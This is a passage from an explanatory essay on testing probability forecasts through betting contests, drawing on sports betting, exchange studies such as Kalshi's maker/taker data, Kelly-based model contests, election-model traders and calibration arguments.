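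Rewarding disagreement helped with both kinds of stake until γ became too large. The proof was for equal stakes, but these lost money at every setting. Only Sharpe stakes, which put more money on favourites, made a profit. For a favourite that the model rates at 85% against a price of 80%, the rule stakes about six times as much as for a long shot rated at 25% against 20%. Bets on favourites also lose least to the favourite-longshot bias, so the bias may account for some of the profit. Hubáček and Šír found slightly better value on home teams, but no bias large enough to trade on by itself.

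The paper reports that the profits are statistically significant. The standard errors, about 0.14 points at the best setting, come from ten training runs on the same games. They measure how much the network varies between runs but don't account for luck in the game results. The best γ was also chosen from six values tried on those same games.

In a simulation with no margin, Hubáček and Šír kept a bettor's accuracy at picking winners at about 70% and varied only the correlation between her forecasts and the market's. With equal stakes, she made 3.1% when the correlation was 0.85 and lost 5.5% when it was 0.95.

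Wunderlich and Memmert reached a similar result in a simulation, which Wunderlich describes in more detail. They generated true probabilities, added errors to produce the bookmaker's odds and the bettor's forecasts, and varied the size and correlation of the errors. When both sides were equally accurate, the bettor nearly always made money. The bettor's return fell as the errors became more correlated and rose as both sides became less accurate, because a less accurate bookmaker leaves more errors to exploit. With everything else constant, a more accurate bettor earned more, so returns carry some information about accuracy. But randomly chosen bets on real tennis matches can produce impressive returns over 50 or 100 bets.

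Hubáček and Šír point out that the simulation adjusts errors directly, which nobody can do in practice because the true probabilities are unknown. Their training objective needs only the odds and the results.

### Picking winners and stating probabilities

In the sports literature, a model's "accuracy" often means the share of winners it picks, which is a poor guide to betting profit. Someone who always picked the bookmakers' favourite would have been right in 69% of NBA games, but would have lost the bookmakers' margin by betting on those picks. Zimmermann (2017), in *Wages of wins*, tested models on college basketball, the NBA and American football and found that the most accurate were not always the most profitable. The payout depended on which matches a model got right, because a winning bet on a favourite pays little.

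Walsh and Joshi (2024) asked whether a bettor choosing among several models should prefer the one that picks the most winners or the one with the best calibration. They trained models on several NBA seasons and bet on one further season at published odds. Choosing by calibration gave an average return of +34.69%, compared with −35.17% when choosing by share of winners picked. *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting* (2024) reports this as average returns 69.86% higher, but the difference is 69.86 percentage points.

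The direction of the difference makes sense, because a bettor compares a probability with a price, while the share of winners picked depends only on whether each probability is above or below 50%. Cleo, who says 95% when Ben says 60%, picks the same winners as Ben. The size of the difference is less certain, because it comes from a single season, and gains and losses of 35% are far larger than anything Hubáček and Šír found over nine seasons of the same league. Walsh and Joshi did not compare calibration with a proper score, which would also penalise Cleo. Calibration alone would not be enough to make a profit, because someone who copied the bookmaker's scaled probabilities would be nearly perfectly calibrated but would never find a bet worth making.

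### Makers and takers on an exchange

On an exchange, bettors set the odds themselves. A maker posts an offer and a taker accepts it. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied Kalshi, an American exchange whose contracts pay $1 and trade at whole numbers of cents. In May 2025 they looked at a contract on whether consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April. A taker could buy YES at 32 cents or NO at 72 cents. Together these cost 104 cents, so the gap between buying and selling prices works as a 4% margin.

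Takers also paid a fee of 0.07*P*(1 − *P*) per contract at price *P*, which comes to about 1.5 cents here. A taker should therefore buy YES only if her forecast is above 33.5%, and NO only if it is below about 26.6%. Forecasts in between lead to no bet, so a betting test cannot distinguish between them. Only $33.60 of YES contracts were available at 32 cents, and the next contracts would have cost 33 cents.

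A maker could instead offer 30 cents for YES and pay no fee, but might find no seller. The last trade had been at 28 cents, probably because a taker had accepted a maker's offer at that price. A researcher who assumes that a model could have bought at the last traded price may therefore be giving it a maker's price while ignoring the risk that a maker's offer finds no seller.

Bürgi and colleagues collected 313,972 prices from 46,282 contracts between 2021 and April 2025. Prices were informative, and their average error fell as contracts approached their close. But the favourite-longshot bias was strong. On average, buyers who paid 10 cents or less for a contract lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents earned a small positive return. The bias appeared at high and low trading volumes, and in markets on weather, finance and economics.

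The average return over all contracts was about −20% before fees, although one trader's loss was another's gain. A contract that costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time returns −40% on average. The person on the other side pays 95 cents, wins 97% of the time and makes 2.1%. The two returns average −19%, even though one trader loses 2 cents on average and the other gains 2 cents. So the bias heavily affects a test that stakes $1 on every bet, much more than one that buys a single contract each time.

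Makers, who post offers, lost 9.64% on average, and takers, who accept them, lost 31.46%. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more gained 2.6%. To explain this, Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders with the most extreme beliefs become takers because they don't want to risk missing the bet, and traders with milder beliefs become makers. Disagreement alone did not fit the data, because it implied that makers should earn most on cheap contracts, where they lost money. The model fitted once the average trader's belief was about 9% of the way from the true probability towards 50%, so that a 5% chance looks like 9%.

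Shin's explanation cannot apply here, because Kalshi has no single bookmaker who can shade the odds. Bartlett and O'Hara make the same point using 41.6 million earlier and later trades on the exchange. They compared markets about one person or company, in which someone may have inside information, with markets on subjects such as share indices and inflation. In February 2026, for example, traders bet on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl, and the YES price fell from about 70 cents to 30 after members of a university fraternity heard of the family's plans.

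Makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in markets about one person or company, where inside information should hurt them, compared with only 0.82 cents in other markets. In the first group, they won on 63.4% of contracts, gaining 16.34 cents on average when they won and losing 23.13 when they lost. They profited despite the insiders because other takers overpaid for YES at every price level, including the middle of the range, where the favourite-longshot bias would predict little error.

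The bias may be shrinking. Bürgi and colleagues measured it by how much a contract's average profit rises with its price, and their estimate fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in 2025. They thought the bias had survived because the markets were small, the returns were risky and the pattern was unknown, and they wondered whether publishing it would remove it. But *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026), a study of sports contracts in three leagues, found that shortly before expiry, cheap contracts still won less often than their prices implied and expensive ones more often.

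Joshua Della Vedova's paper *Who Profits from Prediction Markets? Execution, not Information* (February 2026) tries to separate forecasting from getting a good price. According to LeCompte's *Prediction Versus Execution*, it splits each trade's return into one part for whether the trader picked the winning side and another for the price paid relative to the contract's final value. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* gives the main results, from 222 million trades. Ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. Among human traders, skill at picking the winning side and skill at getting a good price were almost unrelated, with a shared variance under 1%.

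Much of the difference came from timing. On average, automated traders bought more than eight days before a contract settled, and casual traders about three days before. A trader who pays 50 cents and is right 55% of the time makes an average of 5 cents per contract, while one who pays 85 cents loses 5 cents even though she is right 80% of the time.

The share of winning sides doesn't measure forecast quality, though. A trader who buys only 90-cent contracts will be right about 90% of the time without any skill. A maker who buys YES from one customer and NO from another on the same event is right exactly half the time and earns the spread. The result doesn't show that good probability forecasts are useless to a trader, but it does show that large profits can come from posting offers and trading early. A tester therefore can't credit a trading program's winnings to its forecasts without knowing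 how it traded.

### The case for market odds

Market prices are still hard to beat, and *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money”* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, explains why. People who trade for fun or as a passive investment provide the profits that attract well-informed traders, who correct the prices. If uninformed traders bring in too little money to cover the operator's cut, informed traders have no reason to take part and pricing errors can persist.

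The evidence from sport is strong. Wunderlich used almost 15,000 football matches to rate teams with the Elo system, which raises or lowers a team's rating after each match. Ratings updated from the pre-match odds predicted later matches better than ratings updated from the results, so the odds for a match contained more information about the teams than the score did. In other work, he found that first-half goals did not improve forecasts of the second half once the pre-match odds were known. In earlier work, Hubáček and Šír tried and failed to train a model that turned the odds into better probabilities than the bookmaker's.

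Competitors also cannot shift a market's price the way Ada shifted the price in the shared pot, unless their bets are large. Researchers can repeat the test years later with a new model and the same file of odds.

The margin limits how well betting profit tests a forecaster's accuracy. At fair odds, a Kelly bettor's log growth on every match is her log score minus the market's. At odds of 1.60 and 2.40, a bettor who gives the favourite a 64% chance backs the favourite, and her forecast is compared with 62.5%. One who gives the favourite 57% backs the opponent, and her forecast is compared with 58.3%. One who gives the favourite 61% places no bet, so the match doesn't test her forecast. If the margin is removed from the odds, every match can be compared, but only as accurately as the conversion from odds to probabilities allows.

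If a market has a known bias, a forecasting model should also be compared with a betting rule that uses only the price. On Kalshi, the rule could be to offer to buy favourites, which earned makers 2.6% on average, though some offers would go unfilled. If the model earns no more than the rule, its profit may come entirely from the bias.

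## When the bets are placed

Prices and forecasts often keep changing until the result comes in, so a forecaster's profit also depends on when the bets are placed.

### Darts, round by round

Makhamra and colleagues also ran their darts betting game with a single bet at the start of each game. The five models ranked in the same order as with a bet every round, but the margins were smaller because there were 362 bets instead of 2,465. The Massey model beat logistic regression by 7.2, compared with 42.6 when bets were placed every round.

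The order changes if the tester looks at each round separately. The table gives the Brier scores for five of the eleven rounds, with the best in bold.

| Round | Games still going | Massey | Basic sim. | Adjusted sim. | Null | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 362 | **0.2372** | 0.2425 | 0.2443 | 0.2500 | 0.2571 |
| 4 | 361 | **0.1678** | 0.1729 | 0.1735 | 0.1759 | 0.1807 |
| 7 | 203 | 0.1573 | 0.1541 | **0.1509** | 0.1666 | 0.1867 |
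| 8 | 105 | **0.1834** | 0.2013 | 0.2057 | 0.1937 | 0.2057 |
| 9 | 37 | 0.1545 | **0.1232** | 0.1279 | 0.1613 | 0.1754 |

A tester who bet only in round 7 would have ranked the adjusted simulation first and the Massey model third. Betting only in round 8 would have left the adjusted simulation tied for last. All 105 games that reached round 8 had also gone through round 7, so a shift this large looks more like chance in a small number of games than a real change in the models.

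When each round's difference in Brier score is multiplied by its number of games, the Massey model beats the adjusted simulation by 12.3 over all rounds. The first five rounds contribute 12.6, and the other six contribute −0.3. So the evidence that the Massey model is better comes entirely from early forecasts, and the two are about level after round 5.

The 2,465 bets also rest on only 362 results, and long games count for more than short ones, although nobody decided that they should.

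### Bets that stay open

In the darts game, each bet stands until the game ends, but a bettor on an exchange can sell what she holds if she changes her mind. Beuoy uses this kind of trading to compare forecasts that change over time, such as a basketball team's chance of winning as the game goes on. He treats each model as a Kelly bettor that trades with the others whenever a forecast changes. Valuing the open bets at the latest price, which is called marking to market, shows which model is ahead before the game ends.

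In Beuoy's example, two forecasters, Bob and Alice, each start with $50 and give the home team's chance of winning at the start of every quarter. The home team wins. Bob and Alice give the same four probabilities in different orders, so both have an average Brier score of 0.145.

| Start of quarter | Bob | Alice | Price | Bob's trade | Value of Bob's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.65 | buys 33.0 contracts | $50.00 |
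| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | sells 33.0 | $45.05 |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 0.665 | sells 33.3 | $45.05 |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | buys 33.3 | $40.55 |

Bob buys at 0.65 and sells at 0.50, which costs him $4.95. Then he sells at 0.665 and buys back at 0.80, which costs another $4.50. He has lost $9.45 to Alice by the start of the last quarter, when neither holds any contracts and they agree on the price.

The first price is the average of the two forecasts, weighted by wealth, as it was for Ada, Ben and Cleo. Once Bob and Alice hold contracts, the price at which purchases equal sales is

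price = Σ*pb*/(1 − Σ*pw*)

In this formula only, *p* is a bettor's probability, *b* is her bankroll (the cash she has left) and *w* is the number of contracts she already holds, which is negative if she has sold them. Beuoy scales the money so that the bankrolls add up to 1 at the start.

With open bets, the price is still a weighted average of the forecasts, but the weights are the bettors' marked-to-market wealth. That wealth depends on the price, so the formula solves for the one price that equals the weighted average it produces. Suppose Bob had only come down to 60% at the start of the second quarter while Alice stayed at 50%. He has 0.286 in cash and 0.330 contracts, and she has 0.714 in cash and −0.330 contracts. The price is then 0.529/0.967, or 0.547. At that price Bob has 46.6% of the total wealth and Alice has 53.4%, and the average of their forecasts weighted by those shares is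 also 54.7%.

A Kelly bettor with open bets behaves as if she had sold everything at the current price and started again with the proceeds, so each forecast except the last is settled at the next price instead of the final result. This makes profit depend on the order of the forecasts, which an average score ignores. Bob was late twice, and each delay reduced his profit.

One drawback is that Alice would have made the same $9.45 if the home team had lost, since neither she nor Bob holds any contracts at the end. Her profit comes from Bob moving to her number, and the method counts that as evidence in her favor. If 80% was a mistake, she profited because she made it before Bob did. Beuoy raises a similar doubt in his introduction, asking whether a forecaster who reaches a number early was prescient or just lucky, but with only two models in the contest, their agreement is the only evidence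 available.

### How often the contest picks the right model

Beuoy tested the method on a simulated game like volleyball, in which the first team to 100 points wins, provided it is at least two points ahead. One model knew the true chance that a team would win each point, and the other used a wrong value. After each of 10,000 games, he checked whether the correct model had more money, a better average log score and a better average Brier score.

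| Correct model | Incorrect model | Betting contest right | Average log score right | Average Brier score right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% per point | 53% per point | 55.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| 53% per point | 50% per point | 76.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| 50% per point | shifts towards the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| 50% per point | drifts at random | 74.4% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

The first two rows use the same pair of models with the roles reversed. The average scores do better than the betting contest in one row and worse in the other. Over both rows, the contest is right 65.7% of the time and the average scores 65.2%. A team that wins 53% of points wins about 80% of games, and a team that wins 50% of points wins half its games. The average scores were right at almost exactly those rates, so in a single game they seem mostly to identify whichever model favoured the winning team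 more.

The contest has a clear advantage in the last two rows, where the incorrect model's forecast moves for no good reason. That model keeps buying after its forecast jumps and selling after it drops, and the steadier model takes the other side each time. Because the bets settle at the next price, the incorrect model's losses add up without depending on the final result, which is mostly luck. The correct model's average share of the money after 100 points was about 58% in both of these rows, compared with 52% or 53% in the first two.

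Beuoy then took eleven point probabilities, from 45% to 55%, and paired each one as the correct value with each of the other ten as the incorrect value, which makes 110 scenarios. He played 50 games in each scenario, carrying the winnings over from game to game, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table counts the scenarios in which each method picked the correct model more often.

| Games played | Betting contest better | Tie | Average log or Brier score better |
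|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 14 | 46 |
| 5 | 98 | 1 | 11 |
| 25 | 76 | 31 | 3 |
| 50 | 61 | 47 | 2 |

After one game the methods are about even, and after five the contest is ahead in nearly nine out of ten scenarios. The table doesn't show by how much, and with 1,000 repetitions a difference of a percentage point or so could be noise. In every scenario, one of the two models is exactly right, which never happens outside a simulation.

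On real sports forecasts, the betting method can favour a different forecaster than the average log and Brier scores do. When Seattle played Philadelphia in the NFL in December 2023, ESPN's model had the better average scores because it favoured Seattle, the eventual winner, for most of the game. But with 33 seconds left and Seattle four points behind, ESPN gave Seattle an 18.8% chance of winning, while a rival model, Open Source Football, gave it 29.4%. Seattle scored a touchdown on the next play, which cut ESPN's share of the money from 46% to 37%, and ESPN finished with 39.8%. The same disagreement occurred with the 2022 forecasts for baseball's National League East. FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting site, had better average scores than its rival FanGraphs but finished with 45.9% of the money, because FanGraphs' forecasts reflected the Mets' rise and the Phillies' decline earlier.

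Beuoy's longest example is a betting contest between his own basketball model and FiveThirtyEight's over the 84 games of the 2023 NBA playoffs, with more than 31,000 plays. Each started with half the money, and FiveThirtyEight finished with 63.8%. Much of the gain came from one play. In the sixth game of the Eastern Conference finals, Boston trailed Miami by a point when Derrick White caught a rebound and tipped the ball in at the buzzer. With the ball in White's hands and a second left, FiveThirtyEight gave Boston a 19% chance and Beuoy's model gave it 5%. The basket raised FiveThirtyEight's share from 47% to 69%.

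Beuoy defends the jump as ordinary Bayesian updating, since an unlikely event should count heavily in favour of whoever thought it less unlikely. That is a fair point, but the bet existed only because the scorer recorded the rebound and the shot as separate events, which created a round of betting between them. Without that one play out of 31,000, FiveThirtyEight would have finished with roughly 40% and lost the contest.

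### A trader who believes an election model

In Beuoy's contest, the models' forecasts together determine the price. The economist Rajiv Sethi and his co-workers instead use virtual traders, each following one election model and trading at the prices on a real exchange.

Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2021), in *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections*, first tried this on the 2020 presidential election. The forecasts came from The Economist's model and the prices from PredictIt, an American exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract. The test covered 13 competitive states over the 216 days from 1 April to 2 November, the day before the election. The trader started with $1,000 for each state and had logarithmic utility, so she bet by the Kelly rule and reinvested.

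In Wisconsin, for example, the market gave Biden a better chance in April than the model did, so the trader began by selling Biden contracts. She started buying them back towards the end of the month and kept buying, unevenly, until the election. By 2 November the model gave Biden a 97% chance in the state, and the trader had $90 in cash and 1,484 contracts, together worth $1,089 at that day's price. Biden won and she ended with $1,574, a gain of 57%. If he had lost, she would have had only the $90.

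Over all 13 states she turned $13,000 into $15,045, a return of 16%. She lost 66% in Florida and 39% in North Carolina, where the model had favoured Biden but Trump won. The payoffs are before PredictIt's fee of 10% of profits, which would have cost her at least $334 and reduced her return to at most 13%.

The average daily Brier scores were almost the same, 0.1523 for the model and 0.1539 for the market. The market was more accurate in the spring, especially in April, and the model was more accurate from September. An average of the two forecasts scored 0.1499 and beat both on each of the last 26 days, because the model's worst mistakes were overconfident forecasts in states such as Florida, and the market's were underconfident forecasts in states such as Minnesota.

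Sethi and colleagues also checked how much of the profit depended on close results. If Trump had won any one of Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin, the trader would still have made money. If he had won both Arizona and Wisconsin, which Biden won by a combined 31,141 votes, she would have lost $187. They suggest reporting the number of close states that would have to flip before betting on a model's forecasts loses money, which here is two.

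Sethi, Seager and colleagues have since extended the test several times. In *Models, Markets, and Prediction Performance* (2025), they repeated it with weekly data from the 2016 election and again found a modest profit. In *Evaluating Prediction Mechanisms* (2024), they added FiveThirtyEight's forecasts and the congressional races of 2020 and 2022.

### Why not just average the daily scores?

*Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, which covers the elections of November 2024, gives the main argument for testing forecasts with a trader. An average daily Brier score can give a good score to a faulty model whose forecast drifts away and predictably comes back, as long as the drift is towards the eventual winner. A sound forecast shouldn't move predictably. If a forecaster expects her 60% to be 50% in three weeks, she should say 50% now.

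Suppose the market price stays at 0.50 for 30 days. A model also forecasts 50%, except for ten days in the middle when a flaw raises its forecast to 60%. If the event happens, the model's average Brier score is 0.220 and the market's is 0.250, so the flaw looks like skill. If the event doesn't happen, the model scores 0.287. A trader who follows the model buys at 0.50 when the forecast rises and sells at 0.50 when it falls back, so she breaks even either way. That seems right, because the temporary rise in the forecast carried no information.

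Something like this happened in 2024, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026). Trump's chances in Nate Silver's model, Silver Bulletin, climbed for two weeks after the Democratic convention in late August and then slid back. No market price or other model moved the same way. Silver's model was built to allow for a temporary rise in the polls after a convention, so it subtracted one or two points from Kamala Harris's polling averages for several weeks. Her polls stayed flat, so the adjustment raised Trump's chances. Because Trump won, the temporary increase in his chances improved Silver Bulletin's average Brier score.

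The 2024 test used three models, from The Economist, FiveThirtyEight and Silver Bulletin, and prices from Polymarket, an exchange that runs on cryptocurrency. It covered 41 contracts on the presidency, the popular vote, fifteen competitive states, eleven Senate races and thirteen House races. None of the models beat the market on the presidency, but some beat it convincingly in less visible races.

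The trader's profit depends on how much risk she will take. The 2021 version uses a standard family of utility functions with one adjustable number, the degree of risk aversion. At 0 the trader stakes all her money whenever her forecast differs from the price, and one wrong result can ruin her. At 1 she is a Kelly bettor. At 2 she bets about half as much, so with a forecast of 60% and a price of 0.50 she stakes about 10% of her money instead of 20%. In the 2024 test, changing this number within a wide range did not reverse the ranking of the models, but other rankings can depend on how much the bettors stake. Ben and Cleo swapped places when they went from full to quarter Kelly stakes, because Cleo was so overconfident.

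### The same election with a different rule

Crane and Strumpf also tested the three 2024 models against prices on Kalshi, which could not list election contracts before 4 October. Their trader buys one contract a day on the side the model favours and holds it until the result. The table shows her return per dollar staked, before fees. In the last row, she relies on Polymarket's prices instead of a model.

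| Trader believes | Presidency | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin | −0.92 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | −0.92 | −0.83 | +0.05 | +0.58 |
| The Economist | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.07 | – |
| Polymarket | +0.73 | +0.49 | +0.05 | 0.00 (16 districts) |

As in the earlier test, the models lost badly on the presidency and FiveThirtyEight won in the obscure House races. The return of −1.00 in the first column means that The Economist's forecast gave Harris a better chance than the market price did on all 30 days, and every bet on her lost when Trump won. Harris contracts cost about 43 cents on average, so if she had won, the same 30 bets would have made a profit of $1.33 per dollar staked. All 30 bets depended on the same election result, so the size of the loss is very weak evidence of how far the forecasts were from the truth.

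Holding every contract until the result also brings back the problem with the average Brier score. In the example with the ten-day detour, this trader would buy ten contracts at 0.50 and keep them all, so she would gain 5 if the event happened and lose 5 if it didn't. Crane and Strumpf's test avoided this problem because it began in October, after Silver Bulletin's detour was over, but a test that started in August would not.

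The gap on the presidency is smaller in Brier scores than in returns. Kalshi scored 0.185, Silver Bulletin 0.241 and the other two models 0.252. In the Senate races, FiveThirtyEight's score was slightly worse than Kalshi's (0.094 against 0.090), though its trader made 5 cents on the dollar.

FiveThirtyEight's success in the House is harder to judge. Its Brier score was better than Kalshi's in 20 of the 24 districts, and its overall score was 0.192 against Kalshi's 0.241. But the contracts opened only six days before the election, and traders put $236,000 into all of them, compared with $168 million for the two main presidential contracts. That is about $1,700 per district per day. Anyone who tried to make real money from FiveThirtyEight's forecasts would soon have moved the prices.

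Gelman, who counted the 2024 test as a sample of one, also pointed out that markets and public forecasts influence each other. Traders read the forecasts, and a new poll moves both at once, as a surprising poll of Iowa did a few days before the election. If market prices already reflect a good forecast when the simulated trader bets, she can earn little from it, and a model that everybody trusts may show no profit.

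He would rather ask where markets and models each do better. He expects markets to do better with one-off news, such as the weeks of talk about Biden dropping out, which the models had no way to include. He expects models to do better when there is a steady flow of numbers, for example at working out how far one odd poll should shift a forecast. He suggests that bettors start from the market price and use the change in a public forecast to decide how much a new poll should move that price.

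### Stale prices

A price is stale if it is older than the information in the forecast. Suppose a contract on a home win trades at 0.50 at nine in the morning. At noon the home club announces that its best striker is injured, and the price falls to 0.40, which is the true chance of a home win. At one o'clock a model uses this news to forecast a 45% chance.

If the tester pairs this forecast with the nine o'clock price, the model sells at 0.50 and makes 0.10 per contract on average. If he uses the one o'clock price, the model buys at 0.40 and breaks even. The forecast is less accurate than the one o'clock price. The profit at the nine o'clock price comes entirely from news of the injury, which anyone could have read by one o'clock.

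Testing a forecast against a later price can also make a good forecast look poor. If a model gave 50% at nine o'clock, a Kelly bettor who trusted it at the one o'clock price would lose about 2% of her money on a typical bet, though the forecast may have been as good as any at nine.

Daily data make both mistakes easy, because prices can move a lot in an evening. *Movements in the prediction markets, and going beyond a black-box view* (2024) tracks the price of the Harris contract over the 24 hours around the September 2024 presidential debate, and reports that prices on PredictIt and Polymarket moved in the same direction and by about the same amount. Poll-based models can't respond to a debate until new polls come out. A file that lists one forecast and one closing price for the day of the debate therefore compares a price that reflects the debate with a forecast that doesn't.

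Timing matters most on election day, because PredictIt's closing price for that day came after the results. A bet at that price would have been on an outcome people already knew. Crane and Strumpf used the opening price instead. In markets with little trading, the last recorded price may come from a trade made hours earlier. Some of FiveThirtyEight's profit on Kalshi's House districts could therefore come from bets at prices that nobody was still offering.

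### Closing odds

Closing odds are the last odds before a match starts or, for an election, before the results begin to arrive. They usually reflect the most information, so they are much harder to beat than the odds of a few days earlier.

Suppose the price of a home win opens at 0.50 and closes at 0.55, which is the true chance. A bettor whose model gives 53% throughout would buy at the opening price and make 0.05 per contract on average. At the closing price the same bettor would sell, breaking even before the margin and losing money after it. Betting at the opening price tests whether someone could have used the forecast early on, while betting at the closing price tests whether the forecast adds any information to the market's final price. Published returns are hard to interpret unless the researcher says which odds they used.

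Bettors also use closing odds to check their own bets. If *m*₀ is the price a bettor paid and *m*₁ is the closing price, the profit on her contract splits into two parts:

*y* − *m*₀ = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) + (*y* − *m*₁)

A bettor's profit has two parts, how far she beat the closing price and how the result compared with that price. If closing prices are accurate, the second part is luck and averages zero. A bettor who repeatedly buys at 0.50 and sees the price close at 0.52 can then expect to make about 0.02 per contract, even if she has lost money so far.

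The profit made by the time the market closes is far less noisy than the whole profit. A contract bought at £0.50 gains or loses 50p on the result, while its price might typically move by 5p before the match. If bets are independent and gain 2p on average, the average gain would be two standard errors above zero after about 25 bets when measured by closing prices, and after about 2,500 when measured by winnings.

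The 2020 election trader's profit can be split in the same way. On the eve of the election, her holdings were worth $13,038 at market prices, so seven months of trading had earned her $38. She had barely beaten the closing price. The other $2,008 of her profit depended on the results in 13 states on one night.

She may have been lucky in the close states, or the closing prices may have been wrong, and one election isn't enough to tell which. Sethi and colleagues report that on 8 November, when news organisations had already called Arizona and Nevada for Biden, PredictIt's prices still implied only an 86% chance that he had won Arizona and a 93% chance that he had won Nevada. Some traders were convinced that the results would be overturned, and the researchers suspect that people like them had been distorting prices before the vote too. If so, a good forecast would have made its money at settlement,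 as this one did.

So failing to beat the closing price doesn't prove that a forecast is bad, particularly in a market with a known bias. A bettor may also beat it by reacting to news a minute before everyone else, which is a real skill but is little evidence that her probabilities are good. Or she may beat it because her own bets moved the price. In the autumn of 2024 a single trader reportedly bet more than $30 million on Trump on Polymarket, where Trump's price averaged 2.4 percentage points above Kalshi's over the last month. Crane and Strumpf do not estimate how much of that gap was due to him, but a buyer on that scale may well push up the price, which makes his earlier purchases look cheap.

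The bookmaker's margin can also make a bet with a negative expected return look good. Suppose a bettor backs a tennis player at 1.60, and the odds close at 1.55 for that player and 2.50 for the opponent. She has beaten the closing odds, because hers imply a 62.5% chance of winning and the closing odds imply 64.5%. But the closing odds for the two players imply chances that add up to 104.5%, and scaling them to add up to 100% gives her player a 61.7% chance. If that is right, a 62.5p stake, which returns £1 if the player wins, returns 61.7p on average.

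## What winnings say about calibration

With one-contract stakes, Cleo won 24 from Ada over the 100 days, although Ada was perfectly calibrated and Cleo was not. At Ben's prices, the same forecasts would have earned Cleo nothing, because she would have paid 0.60 for contracts worth 0.60 on the 40 risky days and agreed with Ben on the other days. A bettor's winnings are therefore mainly evidence about the odds-setter's mistakes, and much weaker evidence about the bettor's own calibration.

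### A bettor who sees only the price

Suppose a bettor knows nothing about an event except the probability *a* that the odds-setter has stated. She may follow any rule she likes, such as always betting against the favourite, but her stake can depend only on *a*. Call it *s*(*a*) contracts, with a negative number for selling, and let *f*(*a*) be the frequency with which events happen when the odds-setter says *a*. A contract costs *a* and pays *f*(*a*) on average, so at fair odds

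expected profit at price *a* = *s*(*a*) × (*f*(*a*) − *a*)

If the odds-setter is calibrated, *f*(*a*) equals *a* at every price, so the expected profit is zero whatever the rule. If she is miscalibrated, *f*(*a*) differs from *a* at some price she uses. A bettor can then expect a profit by betting only at that price, buying one contract if *f*(*a*) is higher than *a* and selling one if it is lower. So an odds-setter is calibrated exactly when no bettor of this kind can expect to make money from her.

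A tester who uses betting to check Cleo's calibration should have her set the odds, as she did when Ada made 14 from her by selling at 0.95.

The bettor has to choose her rule before she sees the results. With hindsight she could nearly always find a profitable one, because even when a forecaster is calibrated, ten forecasts of 60% will usually not be followed by exactly six events. The odds must also be fair. The football odds in the earlier section were slightly miscalibrated after scaling, but the bookmakers' margin was too large for anyone to profit from the bias.

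Ben could make money from Ada even though her forecasts were calibrated, because he also knew which days were risky. His profit shows that her forecasts left out useful information, but someone who saw only her 30% forecast could not have expected to make money from her.

Calibration therefore depends on what the bettor is allowed to use. *Bet on Features* (2026) makes this explicit for forecasts of quantiles, such as the level that a river will exceed one year in ten. The weakest requirement is that the forecasts are right on average over all cases. The strongest is that they are right given everything known about each case, so a forecaster who fails for any single feature also fails this requirement. Ada meets the weakest requirement but not the strongest. By contrast, Judd points out that an odds-setter who knows the true probabilities expects neither to gain nor to lose money, however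 skilful the bettors are.

### The darts model that always says 50%

At the start of every darts game, the null model gives each player a 50% chance. When it bets at another model's odds, its gap stake is 0.5 − *a*. This depends only on the other model's stated probability, so the null model is the kind of bettor described above. It always bets against the other model's favourite, and it stakes more when that model is more confident.

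Over the 362 games, with a single bet at the start of each, the null model made money betting against three of the other four models. Makhamra and colleagues concluded that these three models systematically overestimated the favourite's chances. They give no standard errors, but their published profits can be used to calculate a limit on the standard errors.

Lai and colleagues describe a test, due to Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid, that divides a bettor's total winnings by the standard deviation they would have if the stated probabilities were right. That standard deviation is the square root of the sum of *s*²*a*(1 − *a*) over all bets. Since *a*(1 − *a*) is never more than ¼, the standard deviation is at most half the square root of the sum of the squared stakes. Here that sum is the total squared disagreement between the two models, which equals the sum of their profits at each other's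 odds. For logistic regression, the profits are 7.9 and 5.3, a total of 13.2, so the standard deviation is at most 1.8.

| Odds set by | Null model's profit | Standard error, at most | Best multiplier | A 70% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.9 | 1.8 | 0.40 | 58% |
| Basic simulation | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.66 | 63% |
| Adjusted simulation | 8.2 | 2.2 | 0.56 | 61% |
| Massey | −1.1 | 0.8 | 1.44 | 79% |

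The multiplier is the factor from MacKay's method in the section on stakes. It shows how much to stretch or shrink a model's departures from 50% to get the best Brier score on these games.

Logistic regression and the adjusted simulation were clearly overconfident, because the null model's profits are about four standard errors above zero. The evidence against the basic simulation is weaker, at about two standard errors. The Massey model may have been too cautious, as Makhamra and colleagues also suspect, but a loss of 1.1 could easily be luck.

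These totals don't show where on the probability scale a model goes wrong. A model that was overconfident at 60% and too cautious at 90% could leave the null model with no profit.

The profits don't show that the null model is a good forecaster, either. Both simulations had better Brier scores than the null model at the start of the game. The adjusted simulation lost 8.2 to the null model in bets at the simulation's odds but made 10.3 in bets at the null model's odds. The simulation's probabilities reflected useful information about the players but exaggerated its effect.

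### Good calibration without profit, and profit without good calibration

The null model's profits are evidence about the other models' calibration but not about its own, because a calibrated bettor can earn nothing and a badly calibrated one can earn a lot.

Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on half of all days and 10% on the other half. The bettor can't tell the two kinds of day apart and always forecasts 50%. He is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of all days. The odds-setter can tell them apart and posts 0.90 or 0.10. The bettor buys at 0.10 and sells at 0.90. Both prices are right, so his average profit is zero with either one-contract or gap stakes. With full Kelly stakes, he would typically lose about 31% of his money every day. If they swapped roles and he posted odds of 0.50, the other forecaster would make 0.40 a day from him on average by trading one contract.

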